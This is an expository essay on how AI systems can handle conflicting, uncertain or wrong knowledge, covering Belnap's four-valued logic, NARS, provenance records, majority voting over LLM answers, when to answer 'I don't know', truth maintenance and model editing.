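Belnap's computer stores information for a statement separately from information against it. *On Universally Free First-Order Extensions of Belnap-Dunn's Four-Valued Logic* (2024) explains that this gives four possible values.

| Statement | Information for it | Information against it | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pharmacy opens on Sundays | yes | no | true |
| The bookshop opens on Sundays | no | yes | false |
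| The bakery opens on Sundays | yes | yes | both |
| Whales can fly | no | no | neither |

An "or" statement has information in its favor when at least one of its parts does. So the computer accepts "The bakery opens on Sundays, or whales can fly" because the website supports the first part. The notice provides information against that part but doesn't cancel the website's information for it, so the "or" statement is still supported without any information in favor of flying whales. The computer therefore doesn't accept line 3 of the proof.

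The rule that fails here is very useful. People who know that the keys are in the kitchen or the car, and that they aren't in the kitchen, conclude that they are in the car. Under Belnap's logic, the computer can't rely on this conclusion, because the store might also contain a statement that the keys are in the kitchen. Copeland objects to such logics for this reason. Logicians can't remove explosion without losing something else, typically either this rule or the chaining of implications (from "A implies B" and "B implies C" to "A implies C"). The remaining logic may be too weak to be useful.

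The loss is smaller than it looks, because the builder can still allow the rule wherever the store has no information supporting the alternative being ruled out. If nothing in the store places the keys in the kitchen, the support for "kitchen or car" must come from information that they are in the car, so that conclusion is safe. The computer has to repeat this check whenever new information arrives. It has to do without the rule only in disputed cases, like that of the bakery.

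*Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, 2025) connects a logic of this kind to a language model. For each basic statement, the reasoning program queries the model twice, once on whether it can verify the statement and once on whether it can refute it. The two answers determine which of the four values the statement receives. For a disputed claim, the model could answer yes to both questions, revealing a conflict that a single yes-or-no question would hide.

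Allen shows that the reasoning remains sound and complete, so the program derives exactly what follows from the model's answers under this logic, but those answers can still be false. If a model has learned the myth that people use only ten percent of their brains, it may judge the claim verified and not refuted, and the program will treat it as true.

Belnap's values also don't show how much evidence there is. A statement with a hundred careful observations in its favor and one careless remark against it has the value "both", and so does a statement with one remark on each side.

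### Counting evidence in NARS

The Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), which the AI researcher Pei Wang designed, stores two numbers with each statement to show both the balance and the amount of the evidence. Wang (2001), in *Confidence as Higher-Order Uncertainty*, defines them as

```
frequency  = supporting evidence / all evidence
confidence = all evidence / (all evidence + k)
```

The constant k is normally 1. A system that has seen one crow, a black one, gives "Crows are black" a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.5. After it has seen 10,000 crows, all black, the frequency is still 1 but the confidence is 0.9999. The higher the confidence, the less the next observation can change the frequency. Confidence never reaches 1 for a statement about the world, so the system can always revise such a statement.

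Suppose one neighbor has found the bakery open on 8 of 10 Sundays. The frequency is 0.8 and the confidence is 10/11, or 0.91. After one more Sunday, the frequency will be either 8/11 or 9/11. The difference between these is 0.09, which equals 1 minus the confidence. If another neighbor reports that the bakery was open on only 1 of 5 Sundays, NARS adds the two sets of evidence together, a step that Wang calls *revision*.

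| | Open | Sundays | Frequency | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First neighbor | 8 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Second neighbor | 1 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Together | 9 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.94 |

The confidence rises even though the neighbors disagree, because it depends only on the amount of evidence. The result is closer to the first neighbor's figure, which is based on twice as many Sundays. NARS also keeps the two original reports.

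Contradictory reports like these don't allow NARS to derive any conclusion whatsoever, because it derives new statements only from premises that share a term. A dispute about the bakery, for example, can't produce a conclusion about whales. Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence* describes the system's logic as tolerating inconsistency differently from existing paraconsistent logics.

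When the system has to choose between options, it combines the two numbers into an expectation:

```
expectation = confidence × (frequency − 0.5) + 0.5
```

A bakery that was open on the only Sunday anyone tried it has a frequency of 1 but an expectation of 0.75. One that was open on 19 of 20 Sundays has an expectation of 0.93 and is the better choice. With no evidence, the expectation is 0.5. A larger k would make the system more cautious, and Wang thinks no single value of k is best.

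Unlike Cyc's certainty factors, these numbers have a common unit, pieces of evidence. But Wang doesn't require anyone to have counted the evidence. A person may enter a confidence of 0.9 to express a belief as strong as nine observations would justify. Different people will probably assign these numbers differently, which was the problem with Cyc's.

### When the evidence overlaps

Adding up evidence gives the right result only if the two bodies of evidence share no observations. Suppose the neighbors went to the bakery together on three Sundays and found it open once and closed twice. Then they observed only 12 different Sundays, and the bakery was open on 8 of them. The correct frequency is 0.67 instead of 0.60, and the correct confidence is 0.92 instead of 0.94.

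The error can be much larger when many sources copy one report. If the first neighbor's figures appear on ten websites and the system counts each site as separate evidence, it records 80 of 100 Sundays, with a confidence of 0.99. If the bakery then stops opening on Sundays and the assistant itself finds it closed 20 times, the real evidence is 8 out of 30, a frequency of 0.27. The system calculates 80 out of 120, or 0.67, and still expects the bakery to be open.

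NARS guards against using evidence twice. According to *NAL Specification*, a description of its logic, every input has a serial number, and every conclusion carries a list of the inputs behind it. If the lists for two versions of a conclusion share a number, the system keeps the version with the higher confidence instead of adding up the evidence, because it can't work out how much each shared input contributed. In the example of the 12 Sundays, it keeps the first neighbor's 0.80 and ignores the second neighbor's report, including its two new closed Sundays.

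The lists have a maximum length, so NARS can fail to detect shared evidence behind a conclusion that depends on many inputs. They also can't detect copying that happened outside the system. If the same sentence arrives ten times, NARS gives it ten serial numbers and counts it as ten separate pieces of evidence. To recognize the ten websites as one source, the system would need a record of where each of them got its figures.

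Combining evidence may be a mistake even when the evidence is separate. Perhaps the first neighbor went to the bakery mostly in summer, when it usually opens, and the second went in winter, when it rarely does. The combined frequency of 0.60 would then be wrong in both seasons. The system could have kept both figures in separate contexts, but only if somebody had recorded the season.

### What to record with each claim

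The *provenance* of a piece of knowledge is the record of where it came from and what it was derived from. Zappa (2026), in *Semantic Knowledge Technologies*, proposes that an AI agent build its own memory from claims, each stored with its provenance and the conditions under which it holds.

Zappa's example is a database entry about a protein that carries a sugar chain at position 62. If another database lists a different sugar chain at the same position, a program can't determine from the entries alone whether one of them is wrong. Zappa would add to each entry the organism and tissue, the experimental method, and the source with its release number. The entries contradict each other if the conditions are the same, but both may be right if one describes protein from liver and the other protein from blood.

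A record for the bakery might look like this:

```
claim          The bakery opens on Sundays.
conditions     May to September
source         first neighbor, who went there in person
date           10 Sundays in 2026, open on 8
kind           report by a person
derived from   nothing else in the store
status         admitted
```

Each field prevents a different mistake. The conditions stop the system from merging claims about summer with claims about winter. The date shows when a claim may have gone out of date. The source should name the original observer as well as the page where the system found the claim. For example, several newspapers printed the name "Wilhelm" after an anonymous edit falsely added it to a German minister's first names. A record that listed only the newspapers would make that one edit look like several sources.

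The "kind" entry records whether a person asserted the claim, a curated database supplied it, a program calculated it or a language model extracted it from text. For extracted claims, Zappa would also store the model's version and the original passage. If that version turns out to misread tables, the builder can find every claim it extracted from a table. A conclusion also needs a record of its premises and the method that produced it, so that the system can find the conclusion if a premise turns out to be false. The status shows whether a claim is, for example, a candidate, admitted, contested or retracted.

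Zappa also calls for a declaration of what the store covers. In Belnap's logic, "neither" can mean that there is nothing to know or that nobody has looked. If the declaration covers every shop in town in October 2026 and the store lists no florist, the assistant can conclude that the town had none at that time. Without such a declaration, it should answer that it doesn't know.

These records take extra work and can also be wrong. If a record has six fields and each is wrong 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, about 6 percent of records contain a mistake. According to Zappa, the main risk is in the choice of conditions. If the record has no field for the season, the system will again merge the two neighbors' reports, or report a contradiction where there is none. If it has too many conditions, hardly any two claims will share all of them, and the system will miss real contradictions.

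Most of the proposal has not been built. Software for attaching information to individual statements is available, but nobody has yet worked out the list of conditions. Zappa also doesn't settle how to combine a logical proof with a statistical estimate, and stores the two side by side instead. He accepts that a language model might learn to check and trace its claims without such a store, and says his position would be refuted if one did.

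### Chaudhri's case for formal knowledge

Vinay Chaudhri, who has worked on knowledge-based AI for three decades, argued in February 2026 that explicit knowledge would fix language models' basic errors. In Undark's *How to Solve AI's 'Jagged Intelligence' Problem*, he calls for a public database of formal knowledge about fields such as medicine, law and economics. He says current models have to guess because they infer everything from text and have no clear rules about the world. With a formal database, developers could look up what a system knows, regulators could verify it, and users could have tools "mathematically guaranteed not to make idiotic mistakes". He admits that earlier attempts were inconclusive, but expects generative AI to speed up writing the database.

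Cyc is the largest of those attempts, and it supports part of his argument. It can show every step behind an answer and the source of every statement it used. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, a hospital group, researchers had found statistical links, many of them accidental, between patients' mutations and their diseases. Cyc used its explicit knowledge to look for a chain of causes that could explain each link. One chain, from a mutation to early osteoporosis, implied that the patient should also have slightly raised vitamin D. Researchers could check this in the patient records, a test that the statistics alone had not provided.

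Cyc also shows how much work general knowledge takes. Lenat and Marcus put the effort at 2,000 person-years for tens of millions of assertions. That total works out to roughly 5 to 25 minutes per assertion. In 1995 Lenat expected that a million handwritten assertions would be enough for Cyc to start learning much of the rest from text. In 2023 people were still checking each assertion by hand, and he and Marcus conceded that Cyc's knowledge was often not broad or deep enough. Larger teams made things worse because their members' work didn't fit together. A public database with contributors from every profession would have this problem on a much larger scale.

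Generative AI could do much of the writing, as Chaudhri hopes, but people would then have to check it. Lenat and Marcus asked GPT-3, a model from 2020, to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris into Cyc's language. The result looked plausible but named the date as the thing that touched the object. Newer models are far better at this, but when the AI system Aristotle translated textbook mathematics into Lean in a recent test, about a third of its formal statements were wrong. Medicine and law are harder to formalize than mathematics.

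Chaudhri's main example is also weaker than it seems. He attributes the success of Google's models at Olympiad mathematics to explicit rules that researchers added. Google's 2024 system wrote its proofs in Lean, but the version of Gemini that reached the gold-medal standard in 2025 worked in ordinary language. Language models can therefore become much more reliable at mathematics without a formal store of knowledge.

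A proof from Cyc's database shows only that a conclusion follows from what people wrote there. Almost everything in Cyc is true only by default, such as the statement that people love their children. Even a program that reasons flawlessly from such statements will sometimes be wrong, however formally they are written, because the world has exceptions that the writers didn't think of.

The guarantee is most useful where people make the rules. A tax code has an official text, and each rule has an effective date, so a specialist can compare the formal version with the original line by line. A builder who wants to follow Chaudhri would do well to start with such rules and use other methods for most of what people know about bakeries, illnesses and one another.

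## Reasoning and acting on partly wrong knowledge

Most answers depend on several pieces of knowledge used one after another, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. If an answer takes 100 steps, each step is right 99 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, then the probability that every step is right is

```
0.99^100 = 36.6%
```

If each step in a chain of reasoning is right 99 percent of the time and errors are independent, the chance that the whole chain is right is about 90 percent for 10 steps and about 0.004 percent for 1,000. For a 100-step chain to be right 99 percent of the time, each step must be right about 99.99 percent of the time.

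This calculation assumes that a single error ruins the result and that nothing later repairs it. It is too pessimistic when errors partly cancel out. If a carpenter lays 100 boards side by side, and each is about a millimeter too wide or too narrow at random, the total width will typically be off by about 10 millimeters, because the typical sum of random errors grows with the square root of their number. But if a faulty ruler makes every board a millimeter too wide, the total is off by 100 millimeters.

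It is also too pessimistic when later steps expose earlier mistakes. A driver who takes a wrong turn and then can't find the bridge mentioned in the directions knows to go back. If later steps reveal 90 percent of errors and the system corrects them, only 0.1 percent of steps leave an uncorrected error, and a chain of 100 steps succeeds about 90 percent of the time.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

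Early computers ran on vacuum tubes, which often failed. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, worked out how to build a reliable machine from such parts. His simplest method feeds the same information to three identical machines and accepts the result that at least two of them give. If each machine is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

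```
3 × e² − 2 × e³
```

For e = 10%, this gives 2.8 percent, so the majority of three independent votes, each 90 percent accurate, is right 97.2 percent of the time. With five votes, this rises to 99.1 percent.

The part that counts the votes can fail too. In the most favorable arrangement, voting at every stage keeps errors from building up as long as this part fails less than a sixth of the time. With a failure rate of 8 percent, for example, the error rate settles at about 10 percent, no matter how many stages follow. With a failure rate above one sixth, the output gradually becomes unrelated to the input. For complete circuits, von Neumann's proof requires a failure rate below 0.73 percent.

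This method roughly triples the number of parts for every step in the chain, so a chain of 160 steps would need about 2 × 10^76 times as many parts. Von Neumann therefore proposed replacing each wire with a bundle of wires that all carry the same signal. The bundle counts as "yes" if at least 93 percent of its wires are on, and "no" if at most 7 percent are. With parts that fail 0.5 percent of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions in about 3 percent of operations, but a bundle of 10,000 does so in about 3 out of 10 billion. He calculated that a computer with 2,500 tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors, which was impractical at the time.

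His design also shuffles the wires in each bundle between stages. The part that restores a weakened signal splits its output into several wires, so any error in that output appears on all of them. If those wires went into the same vote at the next stage, they could outvote a correct signal. Von Neumann warned that without shuffling, a machine could retain its mistakes and perpetuate them.

### A million steps without an error

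In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues applied the same idea to language models. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Leading models of the time mostly failed with more than five or six disks when writing out the whole solution at once.

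The researchers made each move a separate task for gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. The model received the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and had to give the next move and the resulting position. It never saw the rest of the solution, so a long text couldn't confuse it. For each move, the software kept asking the model until it had given one answer three more times than any other.

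The software also discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Short answers were wrong about one time in 1,000, but those longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about one time in ten. A long answer to such a simple question usually meant that the model's reasoning had become confused.

If a single answer is right with probability p, and the right answer competes with one wrong alternative, the probability of completing s steps with a required lead of k votes is

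```
(1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)^(−s)
```

For the puzzle with 20 disks, this gives the following chances of finishing without an error.

| Required lead | 0.1% of answers wrong | 1% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 2 votes | 35% | practically 0 |
| 3 votes | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 votes | over 99.9% | 98.9% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even very long tasks need few votes per step. In the actual run, the system made every move correctly. The first three valid answers settled the great majority of moves, though one move took 18 rounds of voting.

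The errors were nearly independent. When the researchers tested the model twice on the same 10,000 moves, it got no move wrong both times. But in the full run, the first two answers to a move were both wrong more often than expected by chance. Discarding long and badly formatted answers made this less common.

The puzzle was also unusually well suited to the method. It came with a correct strategy and an obvious division into steps, and the software could immediately check whether two answers agreed. A short computer program can also solve it. Planning a medical treatment, for example, has none of these advantages.

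### When the same step keeps going wrong

Voting helps only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. If a model is right 40 percent of the time on some step and otherwise always makes the same mistake, a majority vote over three answers is right 35 percent of the time, and a vote over five is right only 32 percent of the time.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found such steps in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two groups of pieces on a row of squares have to swap places. The models tested handled most moves almost perfectly but got a few wrong more than half the time. Because each move was a separate task, later moves couldn't correct an earlier mistake.

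The system first prompts the model several times for the next move and accepts the move if all the answers agree. Otherwise, the model works out the next eight moves from the current position and, separately, from the one before it. A wrong move can lead to trouble a few moves later, and the model can then detect and revise it. The system repeats this and counts the votes for the current move until one option leads by three. With this method, OpenAI's o4-mini could solve the puzzle with up to 13 pieces on each side, which takes 195 moves. When it worked out each move in isolation, it failed beyond 11 pieces, or 143 moves.

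The method saves computation by looking ahead only when the first votes disagree, so it misses any mistake they all agree on. Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models had trouble with mostly different moves, so adding votes from another model might catch some of these mistakes.

### Separate derivations from different premises

Voting doesn't correct a wrong premise that every voter shares. If Meyerson and colleagues had put a wrong strategy in the instructions, the voters would have agreed on wrong moves. If a household assistant has stored that every shop in town closes on Sunday, five copies of it will agree that nobody can buy bread that day.

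Suppose this premise is 90 percent likely to be true, and each copy reasons correctly from it 90 percent of the time. Taking a majority vote of five copies raises the reliability of the reasoning to 99.1 percent, but the conclusion is supported only about 0.9 × 0.991 = 89 percent of the time. More votes can bring this figure closer to 90 percent but not above it, because all the copies share the premise and voting can't correct an error in it.

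A second derivation from a different premise can reveal an error that five copies reasoning from the same premise would miss. For example, the assistant could check the household's receipts to see whether anyone has bought bread on a Sunday. If each derivation is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, two matching results are right 98.8 percent of the time, by the same calculation as for independent sources that agree. The two derivations will disagree 18 percent of the time, and a disagreement shows that at least one of them is wrong.

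Physicists accepted the existence of atoms partly because of this kind of agreement. In the early twentieth century, Jean Perrin compared more than a dozen estimates of the number of molecules in a standard amount of gas, based on phenomena as different as the jiggling of small grains in water, the blue of the sky and radioactive decay. Most of the estimates lay between 6 and 7.5 × 10²³. If atoms didn't exist, there would be no reason for these numbers to agree.

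To find out whether two derivations are separate, the system can compare their recorded premises, as NARS does.

### Using a theory that is known to be false

A false premise can still be safe to use if we know how large its errors are. Newton's mechanics is false, but engineers use it for bridges and cars because its errors at ordinary speeds are far too small to matter. According to Einstein's special relativity, Newton's formula for momentum, mass times speed, gives a result that is too low by a share of

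```
1 − √(1 − v²/c²)
```

where v is the object's speed and c is the speed of light.

| Speed | Newton's momentum is too low by |
|---|---|
| 100 km/h | 4 parts in 10^15 |
| A tenth of the speed of light | 0.5% |
| Half the speed of light | 13% |
| Nine tenths of the speed of light | 56% |

A program that needs momentum to within 1 percent can use Newton's formula up to about 14 percent of the speed of light. A builder can store the formula in a context with this limit, so that the program switches to relativity for faster objects.

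The limit depends on the task as well as the speed. Navigation satellites move at only about 4 kilometers per second, but their speed slows their clocks by about 7 microseconds per day, and the weaker gravity at their height speeds them up by about 45. If engineers ignored these effects, the clocks would gain 38 microseconds per day. Light travels about 11 kilometers in 38 microseconds, so the calculated distances would soon be useless. A tiny error can therefore become serious if it always has the same direction and accumulates.

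We can calculate the errors in Newton's formulas only because we have a better theory. Before 1905, physicists could at most record the range of speeds at which the formulas had passed tests. Most rules of thumb also have no better theory to check them against, so a builder should record the range over which each rule has been tested and treat the rule as doubtful outside it.

### Checking at the moment of use

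A system will never use most of the statements it stores, so a builder can put off checking many of them until the system needs them. If an expert charges 20 cents per statement, checking a store of 860,000 statements costs $172,000. If the system uses only 5,000 of them in a year, checking those costs $1,000.

Checking a statement later, when the system uses it, can also be more useful because the date and purpose are known then. Opening hours that were right last year may be wrong today, and Newton's formula is accurate enough for some purposes but not for others. The system can record the result of the check and when it was made, so that it doesn't have to repeat the check the next day.

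The drawbacks are the delay and the need to know which statements an answer depends on. An explicit store with good records can list those statements, but a language model can't list what it has drawn from its weights, so the system usually has to check the answer instead.

Some statements aren't worth checking even when they are in use. If a statement has a 2 percent chance of being wrong and the check catches 90 percent of errors, the check saves on average 0.02 × 0.9 = 1.8 percent of what an error would cost. For a wasted trip to the bakery that costs $5, this is 9 cents, less than the price of the check. For a mistake that costs $1,000, it is $18, so a check can be worthwhile when a mistake would be expensive, even if all the votes agree.

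### Deciding whether to answer

Suppose a guest with a nut allergy asks the household assistant whether a cake contains nuts. The assistant has a record that it doesn't, and such records are right 98 percent of the time. We count a serious allergic reaction as a loss of $20,000 and missing out on a safe cake as a loss of $5. The assistant can also phone the bakery, which takes time worth $2. The bakery never reports nuts where there are none, but it overlooks them in 1 percent of the cakes that contain them.

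| Choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Answer "no nuts" at once | 0.02 × $20,000 = $400 |
| Telephone, then pass on the answer | $2 + 0.02 × 0.01 × $20,000 = $6 |
| Say "I don't know, so don't eat it" | 0.98 × $5 = $4.90 |

Answering at once is by far the worst choice, although the answer would be right 98 percent of the time. Not answering is slightly better than telephoning. If the baker reads the ingredients from the package and overlooks nuts only 0.1 percent of the time, telephoning becomes the best choice because its loss falls to $2.40.

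Answering at once would be better than not answering only if the probability of nuts were below 5/20,005, or about 1 in 4,000. To support that figure with an audit, specialists would have to check about 12,000 similar records and find no errors. For a question about opening hours, where a wrong answer does no more harm than a missing one, being right more than half the time would be enough.

These calculations need probabilities that match how often the system is right, but many models answer when they shouldn't. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) cites a 2025 index by Jackson and colleagues that penalizes wrong answers but not declining to answer. Only three of 36 models scored above zero. It also cites a 2025 study by Kirichenko and colleagues in which training for reasoning made models worse at declining questions they should not answer, by an average of 24 percent across only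 two pairs of models.

Ravikumar distinguishes between declining for lack of confidence, refusing because of a safety policy, and giving a partial answer. A partial answer is often more useful than no answer. For example, the assistant could say that it isn't sure whether this cake contains nuts, but that the fruit salad contains none.

### The consistent reasoning paradox

Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, argue that an AI sometimes has to say "I don't know" even when its information is correct. Their result concerns *consistent reasoning*, which means that if an AI gets one wording of a problem right, it also gets every equivalent wording right.

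In one of their examples, a patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments, each delivering the drug at its own rate. The goal is to choose how long each treatment lasts so that the total time is as short as possible. If the rates are 1/10 and 1/2 per second, the patient should receive only the second treatment, for 2 seconds. If both rates are 1/2, any division of the 2 seconds between the treatments is equally good.

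Each rate in the question can be an ordinary fraction or a computer program that calculates the number to any desired precision. Infinitely many programs calculate 1/2, so every problem has infinitely many equivalent wordings.

If we choose just one wording of each problem, some AI can answer them all correctly. It calculates more and more digits of the two rates until they differ. This would never end if the rates were equal, but only one of the chosen wordings has equal rates, so a programmer can store its answer in advance.

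An AI that always answers can't be correct on every wording. In a simplified version of the argument, we write a question whose two rates come from programs containing a copy of the AI. While the copy works on the same question, the programs produce 0.5000... for both rates. If the copy recommends the first treatment, the programs make the second rate slightly higher in a later digit, so the correct answer is to use only the second treatment. The AI gives the same answer as its copy and is wrong. More computing time doesn't help, because the programs keep producing zeros until the copy has finished.

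Bastounis and colleagues prove that every such AI fails on infinitely many questions. The paradox is that an AI can solve all the problems in one wording but must make mistakes when it accepts every equivalent wording. They also prove that no program can reliably detect all these mistakes, even when given a correct solution. When a problem has several correct answers, an answer that differs from the given solution may also be right.

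An AI with a time limit can avoid the mistakes. It compares the rates until it finds a difference, and if time runs out first, it says "I don't know". It will never give a wrong answer to these problems, and for any two different rates, a long enough limit lets it find the right answer. With equal rates it always says "I don't know". Bastounis and colleagues prove that no AI without such a limit can perfectly distinguish equal rates from different ones.

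The result depends on several assumptions:

- The AI is a computer program that always gives an answer.
- It has to accept numbers in the form of programs, and questions of any length. For two ordinary decimals like 178 and 179, a simple comparison is enough.
- One of the problems has several correct answers, and a tiny change in its numbers can make most of them wrong.
- An answer counts as wrong if the recommended durations are off by more than 0.1, even if the total time is almost the same.

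The last assumption makes the result less alarming in this example. The AI recommends the wrong treatment, but the patient finishes only an imperceptible fraction of a second late.

A builder could also limit the length of questions. Bastounis and colleagues reply that a human-level AI can't have such a limit, because a person with a scroll bar could find the last digit of a number of any length. Nobody lives long enough to do this for every length. Their more practical reply is that to defeat the AI, a question need be only about 3,300 characters longer than the AI's own program, if both are written in MATLAB. A computer that can store the AI could probably store the question too.

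Ravikumar doesn't apply the theorem directly to today's language models, because they don't reason consistently in this strict sense. He also distinguishes the "I don't know" in the proof from declining to answer below a certain level of confidence. The time-limited AI answers only when it has proved its answer is right, while a language model with 99 percent confidence will still sometimes be wrong.

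Even an AI that proves every answer relies on the numbers it receives. If someone enters the wrong speed for one of two treatments, the AI can prove that the patient should receive the slower one.

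## Correcting an error after other knowledge has been built on it

Suppose the household assistant has stored that every shop in town closes on Sunday, and then receives a photo of customers in the bakery on a Sunday morning. It has to find the incorrect statement, remove or change it, update whatever depends on it, and confirm that the repair hasn't broken anything else. This is much easier if it has recorded which statements depend on which others.

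### Withdrawing a premise

In the late 1970s the computer scientist Jon Doyle designed a *truth maintenance system*, a program that stores the reasons for each conclusion and uses them to make such repairs. *Some Theories of Reasoned Assumptions* (Doyle, 1983) gives reasons the general form "A without B gives C", which means the system should accept C if it accepts A and doesn't accept B. The "without" part lets the system assume, for example, that a bird can fly unless there is evidence that it can't. Doyle argues that a system often has to act before it knows enough, so it has to make assumptions and correct them when they turn out to be wrong.

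Here are six of the assistant's statements with their reasons.

| | Statement | Reason | At first | After withdrawing 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every shop in town closes on Sunday. | premise, from a website | accepted | withdrawn |
| 2 | The sign on the pharmacy's door says "Closed Sundays". | premise, from a visit | accepted | accepted |
| 3 | The bakery closes on Sunday. | 1 | accepted | not accepted |
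| 4 | The pharmacy closes on Sunday. | 1, or separately 2 | accepted | accepted |
| 5 | Someone has to buy Sunday's bread on Saturday. | 3 | accepted | not accepted |
| 6 | Someone can buy Sunday's bread that morning. | assumed without 3 | not accepted | accepted |

The photo contradicts statement 3. The system follows the recorded reasons back to statement 1, so it withdraws that premise and updates the rest in two steps.

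1. It marks everything that depends on statement 1, directly or indirectly, as undecided. This covers statements 3 to 6.
2. It accepts again whatever still has a valid reason. The sign supports statement 4. Nothing supports statement 3 any more, so statement 5 falls with it, and the assumption in statement 6 now applies.

The first step prevents circular support. Suppose the store also contained "The pharmacist is free on Sundays", which was derived from statement 4 and also listed as another reason for it. Without the first step, these two statements could keep supporting each other even after both premises were gone.

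Statement 6 shows a risk of such assumptions. Losing the reason to think that a shop is closed is not evidence that it is open. The photo provides that evidence for the bakery, but applying the same rule to a shop that nobody has visited on a Sunday could lead someone to make a wasted trip.

The system keeps withdrawn statements and their reasons, so it can restore them if the premise turns out to be right. But it depends on a complete record of the reasons for each statement. If the assistant had stored statement 3 without a reason, the system would treat it as a premise and keep it. If the assistant had not recorded the sign, the system would withdraw statement 4 even though there was good evidence for it.

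### Choosing which statement to give up

The table leaves out the premise that the bakery is a shop. The assistant can therefore resolve the conflict by giving up that premise, the one about all shops, or its trust in the photo. Logic doesn't determine which of the three to give up, as in the Duhem–Quine thesis.

*Belief revision theory*, a field that took shape with a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, studies how to make this choice. In their theory, the new statement always stays, and the old ones change as little as possible. Perlis calls the first rule a "recency-prejudice" in *Sources of, and exploiting, inconsistency*. His example is an article about the Hubble telescope that calls Mars the first planet. A reader who knows astronomy will accept most of the article but conclude that the writer meant Mercury.

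Changing as little as possible can preserve the most harmful errors. Giving up the premise about shops removes the support for 50 conclusions, while dismissing the photo as a mistake removes one. A system that minimizes changes would keep the false premise because so much depends on it.

Another criterion is to keep the more reliable statement, but somebody has to rank the statements by reliability, and the editors of Cyc found that such numbers can be arbitrary. A very cautious system could instead withdraw every old statement that might have caused the contradiction. It would then no longer accept that the bakery is a shop, even though nobody had reason to doubt it.

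Perlis recommends using a contradiction as a guide to what to do next. In his example, a robot tries to open a lock with a combination written on a piece of paper, but it doesn't work. The robot first tries the number several more times. If the lock seems fine, the robot suspects that someone wrote the number down wrongly or that rain has smudged it, and tries similar numbers. Until it finds the error, it avoids drawing further conclusions from the disputed statements. The assistant could likewise check the date of the photo or ask about another shop.

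The program also has to find out whether the premise was always wrong or has become wrong. If the shops began opening on Sundays in October, the premise needs an end date, and conclusions about August still stand. If the premise was never true, the conclusions about August lose their support too.

### Why a trained model has no list of dependents

Training a language model adjusts the same weights for every passage, and the software doesn't record how an earlier passage affected what the model learned from a later one, so there is no column of reasons to follow. The model may have learned that the bakery closes on Sunday from a sentence about the bakery, or it may infer this each time from what it learned about shops, and no label in the weights shows which.

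Changing the weights can also affect facts that are logically unrelated to the correction. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) distinguishes effects on other facts about the same person or thing from effects on seemingly unrelated facts that the model represents similarly. It estimates the second kind by comparing the model's internal activity for pairs of facts. This gives a builder a list of facts to test after a correction, but similar activity doesn't mean one fact follows from the other.

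To delete a fact, a builder also has to look at the other facts that support it. If a model forgets that Ann is Ben's mother but still knows that Ben is Ann's son, it can work out the deleted fact. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls this kind of deletion superficial. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, found that also deleting selected supporting facts made the model forget much more thoroughly while keeping it useful.

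### Four ways to correct a model

The most thorough method is to retrain the model without the bad documents, so that it learns everything else from the corrected text. If the bad text came late in training, developers can return to a saved copy from before that point and repeat only the rest. But *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls retraining "prohibitively expensive" as a way of keeping knowledge up to date. Developers also have to find every document that states or implies the error and replace it with a correct one, because without replacements the model may guess.

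Direct editing takes far less computation. A typical method finds the layer of the network where the model's activity on a name most affects the answer, then changes the weights there so that the name leads to a different answer. Liu and colleagues describe an edit that changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. When they gave edited models the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", the models still continued with "English". All nine editing methods they tested failed in this way on all four collections of facts. Language models can have trouble with negation anyway, but that is a weaker explanation for the result of the reverse test. When the researchers used "is not English" as the correction, the edited models again tended to say that her language was English. The edits seem to have connected a name with a word regardless of the rest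 of the sentence.

Early tests made direct editing look much better than it is. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Grete Stern, who married Horacio Coppola. The usual test supplied "Horacio", checked whether the model would continue with "Coppola", and cut off the answer there. Methods that scored about 96 percent in such tests averaged 38.5 percent when a model had to answer by itself. After 1,000 edits in a row, about 10 percent of answers were right.

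*WikiBigEdit* (2025) compared direct editing with further training and with a separate store of corrections. It used 506,035 questions about facts added or changed in Wikidata, a public database, during about five months of 2024. Three direct editing methods ruined the model within a few hundred updates. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) attributes such failures to edits that disturb the strongest patterns in the weights, on which the model's general abilities depend. Further training worked well for the first 100,000 updates and then less well, though blending the new weights with earlier ones made it more stable.

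The store worked best. For each question, the software found the two most similar entries and gave them to the model along with the question. The model almost always answered correctly when the question had the same wording as the entry, and 79 percent of the time when the question was rephrased. This took at most twice as long as answering without the store. As the store grew, though, the software found older entries less reliably.

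A builder can combine these methods by adding each correction to a store immediately and removing the bad documents before the next full training run. The store doesn't change the weights, so a wrong correction is easy to withdraw.

### Facts that a model can state but not use

Even the store hardly helped with questions that needed two facts. To answer "Which company made the device that gave podcasts their name?", the software needs one entry about podcasts and another about the iPod, which the question doesn't mention. The software found both entries in only 10 percent of such cases. A system that looks up one fact, reads it and then searches again should do better.

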